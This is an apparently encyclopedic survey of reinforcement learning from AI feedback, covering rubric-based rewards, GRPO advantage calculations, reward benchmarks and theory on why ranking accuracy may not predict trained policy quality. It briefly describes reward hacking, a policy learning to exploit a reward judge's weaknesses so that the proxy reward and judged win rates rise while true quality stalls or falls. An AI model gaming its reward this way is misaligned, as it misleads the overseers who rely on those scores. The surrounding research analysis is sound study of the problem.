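# Adaptive evaluation criteria in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and whether reward benchmark scores predict policy quality

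## How AI feedback becomes a reward and how reward models are scored

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, called the policy, using judgments from another model instead of a person. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the other model scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use RLAIF mostly for work that no program can check, such as medical advice, long reports and ordinary conversation. Where a program can compare an answer with a known one or run a test, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can train on that check directly.

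The scoring model needs a description of a good response. Since 2025 this has often been a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written separately for each prompt. A rubric can stop being useful partway through training, because once a policy meets nearly every criterion, its responses all get nearly the same score. Several research groups therefore update the criteria during training, but whether this produces a better policy than keeping them fixed is an open question. To choose a reward before training, developers compare reward models on fixed sets of ranked responses, called reward benchmarks. An older question is whether the reward model with the higher benchmark score also trains the better policy.

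### From a constitution to rubrics

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), in which Anthropic researchers set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They sampled two responses to each harmful prompt and asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better followed one of about ten written principles. They combined the model's choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the result, and used its score as the reward. The principles therefore affected the policy only through the preference model's weights. One stated motive was to make it possible to change the training objective without collecting new human labels, but changing a principle still required new AI comparisons and a new preference model.

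*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) removed the intermediate model. In its method, a judge (a language model instructed to score responses) receives the criteria every time it scores a response during training. Changing the criteria only requires editing text, so it is practical to change them in the middle of a run. The paper kept its rubrics fixed throughout training, which makes its method the natural baseline for adaptive ones.

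### One prompt through training

Before training, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts, both working from reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. During training, the policy sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

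Gunjal and colleagues turned the judgments into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation the judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The weights were 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, with pitfalls worded positively ("avoids misinformation") so that meeting them earns points. In implicit aggregation, the judge gets the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This did somewhat better in the paper's runs, but it doesn't show which criteria lowered a response's rating.

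Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, so that the weights add up to 2.9, and the policy samples four responses. One meets everything and scores 1.00. Another misses only the Optional item (0.90), another only the Important one (0.76), and the last only the Essential one (0.66). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that Gunjal and colleagues used, converts each reward into an advantage:

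A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the responses to this one prompt. In the example they are 0.83 and 0.13, and the advantages are +1.31, +0.53, −0.53 and −1.31. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. It limits how much each token's probability can gain from a single update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

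Subtracting the mean makes the reward relative to the group. A response that scores 0.76 loses probability here because the others scored higher on average, but it would have gained probability in a weaker group. This step is uncontroversial because, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, this kind of baseline reduces noise without changing the training objective.

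Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation, which sets the scale of the advantages. If the gaps between the four rewards were a tenth as wide, the advantages would be exactly the same. A group in which the judge found only tiny differences therefore changes the policy as much as one with wide differences, which is a problem if the tiny differences are mostly noise in the judge. Some researchers drop the division. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions on which nearly every response failed and a few succeeded then count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

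Bay and Yearick calculate the size of the effect when responses are scored only as right or wrong. If k of G responses are right, the GRPO update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong responses. With eight responses, this factor is 0.50 when four are right and 0.33 when one is. Without division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the factor is squared, to 0.25 and 0.11, so the update for the harder question shrinks by a larger proportion.

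When all the responses are right, or all wrong, the factor is zero. More generally, if every response in a group gets the same reward, whatever kind of reward it is, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is called advantage collapse, and Bay and Yearick calculate that it would affect 44% of groups of eight responses on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. A graded rubric has more than two possible scores, so exact ties should be rarer, at least early in training. They become common as training approaches saturation, the state in which nearly all of the policy's responses get a high and nearly equal reward.

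*DeepSeekMath* already notes that an old reward model may no longer be enough to supervise the current policy. Its solution was to retrain the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of the earlier data, and then continue training the policy. Two rounds of this improved results, the first more than the second. The reward model gave mathematical solutions only a numerical score, so there were no written criteria to update.

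One test of the fixed rubric as a baseline comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained several policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only, rated 1–10 | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer, rated 1–10 | 31.7% |
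| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by human experts | 34.8% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each add about eight points, and together they add twelve. So part of the apparent benefit of rubrics comes from having a good answer to copy criteria from. In the main experiments, a single generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than a separate rubric for each prompt. HealthBench also favors this method, since it grades by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, avoids this problem. The relative gain over a judge without a rubric was up to 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

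### Scalar reward models, judges and rubrics

A reward model, in the wide sense, is anything that gives a response a score for use as reward. A scalar reward model is a language model that outputs a number and no reasons. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, so that its scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

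Whatever criteria it applies sit in its weights, and changing them takes new preference data and more training.

A judge with a fixed prompt is a general language model that gets the same instruction for every response, such as to rate it from 1 to 10. What counts as good mostly depends on the model. A judge with a rubric gets a similar instruction plus criteria for the specific prompt being answered. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, treats the rubric as the standard and the judge as the evaluator, so either can change while the other stays the same.

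Rubrics do seem to help the judge. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that medical practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved the most. But explicit aggregation requires many judgments, between 112 and 320 per prompt with 16 responses and 7 to 20 criteria. The judge also still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-preference bias (a judge favours text from its own model) and position bias (the order of the responses affects the judgment) as known weaknesses of AI feedback.

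### What a reward benchmark contains

A reward benchmark consists of prompts, each with one response known to be better and one or more known to be worse. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model puts the better response first. For M items, each with a prompt x_m, a better response y_m⁺ and a set Y_m⁻ of worse ones,

accuracy = (1/M) Σ_m 1[ r(x_m, y_m⁺) > r(x_m, y) for every y in Y_m⁻ ]

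where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50% with one worse response and 25% with three.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but GRPO also uses the gaps between them. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 rank three responses in the same order as rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, yet the middle response gets a positive advantage in the first case and a negative advantage in the second. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore train a policy differently, especially if one of them gives the policy's own responses nearly equal scores (low reward variance).

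*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that appears most often in this field. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, with responses from 20 models and some human writers.

| Domain | Prompts | What the better response does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors, some of them subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding a given letter |
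| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user put, not a neighbouring one |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally correct answers |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. To do well on Ties, it should rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a wider gap between the two groups than the spread among the correct answers. Ties is the only domain where the size of the model's scores matters, not just their order. The overall figure is the plain average of the six domains, so one prompt on precise instructions counts about three times as much as one on focus. The highest average in the paper was 84.1, from a scalar model with eight billion parameters that scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

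The benchmark can test a judge by having it choose among the four responses or rate each from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues report whichever method gives the higher score. They found that judges tend to give several responses the same rating. The benchmark gives partial credit for these ties, while in GRPO the tied responses receive equal rewards.

The original RewardBench (2024) uses pairs of responses. Reward models score about 20 points higher on it than on its successor. JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also uses pairs, 350 in all: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Each pair has one objectively correct response and one incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote both, which removes most differences of style, and Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

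Judges see each pair twice with the order reversed, and a contradictory verdict counts as an error. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but a judge that guessed at random would be right both times only 25% of the time. Scalar models score each response by itself, so order can't affect their verdicts, and the two sets of figures are not quite comparable. The best scalar model reached 64.3%. GPT-4o reached 50.9% with a bare prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to work out its own answer first. The reasoning model o3-mini, the strongest in the paper though long since overtaken, reached 80.9%.

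In another of their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 64.3% accurate when judging GPT-4o's responses but only 44.8% accurate on pairs of its own responses. A judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. During training, the policy writes them, and no fixed benchmark contains that policy's responses.

### Measuring the policy

Testing an eight-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, which makes benchmarks appealing. Best-of-N sampling is closer to real use. A fixed model generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with N = 16, and report that benchmark scores correlate far better with best-of-N results than with the results of actual policy training.

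Researchers need a measure other than the training reward to judge a trained policy. The easiest to run are task benchmarks, such as GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval+ for programming, and IFEval for checkable instructions. Task benchmarks mostly cover tasks with right answers, so they are a poor match for AI feedback, which is meant for training on tasks without them.

Human votes cover the rest, but they are slow to collect. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses and converted the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. The results depend a good deal on the instructions given to voters. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and they report that this narrowed the harmlessness gap between two of their comparison models.

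Many studies therefore use a judge to compute a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response to a competitor's. AlpacaEval works this way. Win rates are quick to compute and cover open-ended tasks, but if the judge resembles the one that supplied the reward, a policy that has learned to exploit the reward judge's weaknesses will score well on both the reward and the win rate.

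## Theory of why accuracy and training value can part

Ranking accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which GRPO and other policy gradient algorithms use in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that these gaps can determine how fast a policy improves. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, the true reward rises slowly, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

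### The reward variance theorem

The theorem concerns a policy π that starts at π₀ and maximizes

E_x [ E_y r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Here r is the proxy reward, between −1 and 1, and the averages run over the training prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The reward variance on a prompt is

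Var(x) = E_y [ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ]

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to x. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. A response that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to the variance, however common that kind of response is in a benchmark.

Now take any prompt and any reward function, such as the true reward, and let t be the training time until its average over the policy's responses has risen by γ. Then

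t ≥ C / V^(1/3), with C = min{1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ))} / (8L²J²)

V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. L is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and J is the greatest sensitivity, up to time t, of the network's next-token scores to its parameters. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. If J stays bounded, the minimum time grows without limit as V approaches zero.

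The theorem assumes that the policy turns next-token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses.

A response affects the gradient in proportion to its probability and to how far its reward is from the average. When reward variance is low, all the likely responses score close to the average, so the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the parameters stay near their starting values for a long time. If the parameters hardly move, no measure of the policy's responses can change much, including the true reward.

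The bound is loose. Because of the cube root, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold, and for long responses the L² in the denominator makes that minimum very small. It guarantees slow improvement when variance is low, but when variance is high, training may still be slow or improve the wrong thing.

Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem that directly compares reward models, using a simpler "tabular" policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable score (its logit). For almost any two levels of accuracy, they construct a reward model at one level that trains the policy arbitrarily slowly and another at the other level that trains it fast. In the extreme case, the slow reward model ranks every response correctly, but its scores are all close together. The fast one gives a high score to a single good response and gets nearly every other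 pair wrong, so its accuracy is at most 2/n, where n is the number of possible responses. Its training time is at most roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response, as long as the KL penalty is small.

This proves that such reward models exist, but not that accurate reward models are usually slow. Razin and colleagues say explicitly that accuracy remains desirable. A less accurate reward is more prone to overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls (many papers call this reward hacking). Razin and colleagues present the theorem as describing short training runs, which are common partly because of that danger.

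Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N results than with training results.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a tabular policy can give four responses to its only training prompt, and that there is no KL penalty.

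| Response | Probability | True reward | Narrow reward | Wide reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

The narrow reward orders all six pairs correctly. The wide reward correctly orders only the three pairs that include A, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Its variance is 0.086, compared with 0.0001 for the narrow reward.

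Exact policy gradient changes each response's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (here its reward minus the average reward, with no division). The average true reward, which starts at 0.47, therefore changes at the rate

Σ_y p(y)² · (true reward of y − 0.47) · (proxy reward of y − average proxy reward)

The policy initially improves by 0.0007 per unit of time with the narrow reward and 0.012 with the wide one, so the less accurate reward improves it about 16 times as fast. At those rates, a gain of 0.2 would take about 270 units of time with the narrow reward and 17 with the wide one.

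The wide reward does well here because it correctly ranks the pairs that matter most. Swapping its scores for A and D would leave its variance unchanged, but the true reward would then fall about as fast as it now rises.

The result also depends on the policy. Suppose a weaker policy writes A once in a thousand times and splits the rest equally among B, C and D. The wide reward's one valuable judgment then has little effect on training, and its errors about the other three responses outweigh it. Training with the wide reward lowers the true reward at a rate of 0.007, while training with the narrow reward still raises it at a rate of 0.0007. A developer choosing between these two reward models should pick the wide one for the first policy and the narrow one for the second.

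Razin and colleagues prove a cleaner version of this, in which variance alone makes the difference. Each of two reward models gives a high score to one good response, different for each model, and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first good response and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model. It learns very slowly from the second, which gives nearly all of its responses the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second good response and almost never the first. Both policies start with the same average true reward. A benchmark that gives reward models a single ranking for all policies therefore can't be right for both.

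The same reasoning applies within one training run. Without a KL penalty, we can apply the theorem from any point in training, using the variance at that point. This is the theoretical case for changing a rubric's criteria as training approaches saturation.

### What GRPO changes

The theorem describes plain policy gradient, in which small differences in reward produce small updates. This doesn't hold for GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0 (+0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the last), so a small gap produces as large an update as a big one, unless the rewards are exactly tied and there is no update.

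Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the outcome of the four-response example. If the groups are large, it raises the initial speed to 0.072 for the narrow reward and 0.041 for the wide one, so the policy now trains faster with the accurate reward model. The theorem's result about small gaps therefore doesn't apply directly to GRPO.

Suppose the judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score. The wide reward barely changes, but about four fifths of the variance in the narrow reward is now noise. The division amplifies this noise along with the real differences, and the narrow reward's speed falls to 0.033, below that of the wide one. Under GRPO, the size of the real differences matters only relative to the noise.

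Sampling also adds noise, because a group of 8 or 16 responses gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. Razin and colleagues considered multiplying all rewards by a constant to counter low variance, but warned that this would amplify the noise. In preliminary experiments, scaling didn't change their results. They also report that the theory's implications held in training runs with GRPO, which suggests that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't fully solve the problem of low variance either.

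### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered item equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask how each kind of wrong score affects the growth of the true reward. Their model has one prompt and a linear softmax policy. Each response y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features, and the policy gives it a probability proportional to exp(φ(y)·θ), where θ are the trainable parameters. The exponent is the response's logit, and during training it changes at the rate

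p(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z≠y} p(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y)

where A is the proxy reward minus its current average. The left-hand term is the response's effect on itself. The sum is the effect of other responses, which is positive if they score above average and have similar features. Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of error from this equation.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
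| A poor response scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy learns to write the poor response |
| A poor response scores above the average but below the best one, and starts out more probable than the best one | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on the poor response |
| A wrong score lies below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The response doesn't gain probability |
| A wrong score goes to a very improbable response | Benign | The response hardly affects the updates |
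| A mediocre response scores too low, and starts out more probable than the best one | Beneficial | The mediocre response can't trap the policy |

**Scores below the average.** Training on exact gradients never lowers the average proxy reward, so a response that scores below the initial average stays below average, and its own term in the equation always pushes its logit down. If the reward model misorders two such responses, a benchmark counts an error although neither response would have gained probability. However, the error does harm if one of the two is really the best response, and a low-scoring response can still gain probability if its features resemble those of high-scoring ones. Shang and colleagues used this result to design a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores misorderings among responses that score below the policy's average.

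**Improbable responses.** The factor p(y) makes a response's effect small when its probability is small. Shang and colleagues compare training on the proxy reward with training on the true reward when the two differ only on a rare set of responses. Up to time T, the resulting policies differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses) if the rare set's initial probability is at most

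2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The guarantee weakens quickly with time. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the wrongly scored responses must start with a probability below about one in a million for T = 1, and below about four in a hundred billion for T = 2. In the four-response example, which has B = 1, a gain of 0.2 took about 17 units of time even with the faster reward. It makes sense that rare responses matter little early in training, but the proof doesn't show that they stay harmless through a long run.

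Training on the true reward can favor a mediocre response over the best one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.6, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.39. The average reward is 0.10. If their feature vectors are orthogonal and of length one, training on the true reward raises the mediocre response's logit at a rate of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the best one's at 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The best response loses probability at first because the mediocre one gains so much. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, nearly all its rewards are equal and the gradient almost disappears.

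Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward drops to −0.98, and only the best response scores above it, so the policy moves straight toward that response. At the start, the reward variance is about 20 times higher under the true reward (0.77) than under this proxy (0.04), yet the policy gets trapped under the true reward. Shang and colleagues point out the same pattern in their theorem, where the variance under the true reward starts high and collapses during training. High initial variance therefore doesn't guarantee continued progress.

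Their theorem bounds the time needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. If p is the initial probability of the best response, that time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the true reward, and at most proportional to 1/p with the proxy that undervalues the mediocre response. As p shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit, but their ratio grows slowly. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 3 when p is one in a million. The theorem also applies only when p is very small. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, p must be below about one in a million. The calculation above shows the initial pull toward the mediocre response at a much higher p, but not how long the delay would last.

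The trap is relevant to weighted rubrics because they give partial credit. A response that meets the easy criteria and misses the hard ones is mediocre in this sense, and if the policy writes many such responses and few complete ones, partial credit may slow its learning. Removing partial credit is safe only if the policy sometimes writes a complete response. Otherwise every response gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing. Shang and colleagues cite work on policies that almost never succeeded at first, where giving partial credit early and requiring full correctness later worked better than requiring full correctness throughout. They suggest studying rewards that vary across prompts and training steps.

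Whether a mediocre response is a trap also depends on how similar it is to the best one. If their features point in opposing directions, learning the mediocre response makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. A fluent answer based on the wrong method could have this effect. If the two are very similar, rewarding the mediocre response makes the best one more likely too, and may even be necessary to reach it. A draft that needs one more correction could help in this way.

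Each simplification in the model leaves out something that matters in practice. The model has only one prompt, so training on one question can't change the answers to another. Its linear softmax policy has fixed features, whereas a neural network changes its internal representation of responses as it learns. Exact gradients account for every possible response, including one with a probability of one in a million, which a group of 16 samples would almost certainly miss. The sorting into five kinds is most useful as an explanation of how errors can affect training. A developer can't use it to count the harmful errors in a particular reward model, because that requires knowing the true reward.

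### Low error without low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves more generally that a reward model with low error on its data doesn't guarantee a policy with low regret. Regret is the amount by which a trained policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

A reward model with a low average error can still train a bad policy. Suppose that one response in a thousand in a dataset is bad, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it 1. Every other score is correct and below 1. The average error is only 0.002, but a policy that fully maximizes this reward produces the bad response every time, so its true reward is −1, the lowest possible.

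The regret result is compatible with the finding that errors on improbable responses are benign, because the two cover different situations. That finding assumes that the response is rare under the initial policy and that training is limited in length. The regret result concerns responses that are rare in the data, which the policy may write often from the start or come to write often after long enough training. Most of the responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 other models, so a high score there doesn't rule out either possibility.

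### Rewards that separate equally good responses

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that spreading rewards further apart helps only when the responses differ in quality. Giving equally good responses different rewards does harm, it says, because this trains the policy on a difference that doesn't matter. On this argument, the reward model that spreads a policy's rewards the most isn't necessarily the best choice, although the variance theorem might suggest choosing it.

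One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. Skywork V1, a scalar reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scores slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. If a GRPO group consisted of four correct answers, Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Farah, their advantages would be +1.01, +0.96, −0.74 and −1.23, so the policy would learn to avoid naming Cabal and Farah, the men's doubles champions.

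Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. For responses a and b with true quality u, reward r and a tolerance ε below which a gap counts as a tie,

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b) )

A reward model with low specificity has been called oversensitive. Most benchmark items have one clearly better response, so they test only discriminative ability. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 is an exception.

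A reward model can rank responses of different quality perfectly and still do badly at giving equally good responses similar scores. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in whole-number levels and that the reward equals quality plus an error of less than half a level in either direction. With zero tolerance, such a reward model always ranks a better response above a worse one. But if the errors are uniformly distributed, the scores of 81% of equally good pairs differ by more than a tolerance of a tenth of a level.

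These errors don't necessarily average out over training, because they may depend on something the policy can learn, such as a tone that the reward model scores higher, and that can be easier to learn than giving better answers. The same risk applies to a criterion added to a rubric because the old ones no longer separate the responses. The added variance is useful if the new criterion picks out real differences in quality, but if the responses are equally good, it gives them different rewards for no good reason, and GRPO turns even a small gap into a full-sized update.

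To fix this, they turn continuous scores into a few levels. If there are only two levels of quality and each score is off by less than half the gap between them, a threshold at the midpoint gives perfect discriminative ability and specificity. Nobody knows the right threshold in practice, so their algorithm scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then groups responses whose scores are probably equivalent and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward. If all the responses to a prompt land in one group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is the right outcome if the responses are equally good, but otherwise the policy misses real differences in quality.

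Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouped rewards on four reward models. Grouping lowered the standard RewardBench 2 Ties score of all four, for example from 80.2 to 69.8 for Skywork V1, because it sometimes put correct and incorrect responses in the same group. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the original and the grouped rewards and tested the policies on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the other 14. Grouping therefore often produced a better policy even though it lowered the reward models' benchmark scores.

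The evidence is limited to one base model and three runs per setting, so a difference of one standard deviation is weak support. In one comparison, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouped rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute this drop to a single run in which the policy answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the actual question. The same failure also occurred with the original rewards.

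## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Testing these theories requires knowing the true reward of many responses, and collecting that many human judgments would be too expensive. Researchers therefore use one strong reward model to simulate the true reward. They train or choose other reward models as proxies, optimize a copy of the same policy on each proxy, and score the resulting policies with the strong model. The prompts and training settings also stay the same, so any consistent difference between the trained policies comes from the proxy reward.

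### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design to measure overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, both with best-of-N sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm.

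As optimization went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the true reward well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

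For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. It is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. RewardBench 2 used best-of-16, which stays close to the starting policy, so a proxy's errors can do little harm. This may be another reason why the benchmark predicts best-of-N results better than training results.

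Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher true reward, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

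They also suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis were true in general, a good benchmark would be enough to choose a reward model.

### Accuracy in two studies from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality directly. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, each time flipping a different share of the labels, and optimized a policy on each. Every reward model then took a turn as the truth, with the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 combinations of truth and proxy from only ten optimized policies. They measured the quality of each policy by

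(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average true reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized on the proxy, and π* the policy optimized on the truth with the same settings. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing.

The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems to understate the average trend, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

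In one simple case, accuracy would settle the matter. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of any gain in proxy reward that is a real gain is then

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_z²) = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

where σ_r² and σ_z² are the variances of the true reward and the noise. At 75% accuracy, half the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths of it is. But with noise of this kind the true reward could never fall while the proxy reward rose, as Gao and colleagues point out, and in their experiments it did fall. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in best-of-N sampling. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels was the truth, true reward hardly fell as N grew. When the truth was the reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, true reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

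The choice of test items also changed how well accuracy predicted policy quality. Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when the test paired a top-ranked response with a middling one, while pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further toward high-quality responses than best-of-N does, so the proxy needs to rank those responses correctly.

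Rewriting the test prompts to differ from the optimization prompts weakened the correlation for PPO, even when the meaning stayed the same. Matching the subject of the prompts didn't reliably help. For PPO policies, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted quality on mathematics worse than accuracy on any other category did. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most measures. This advantage largely disappeared when Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons constant.

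Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. They used PPO to train T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, language models with about 60 million to 770 million parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues saved these reward models at different points in their training, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. They then scored the trained policies with three independent reward models. The policies trained with reward models of intermediate accuracy scored highest for all three qualities and all three policy sizes.

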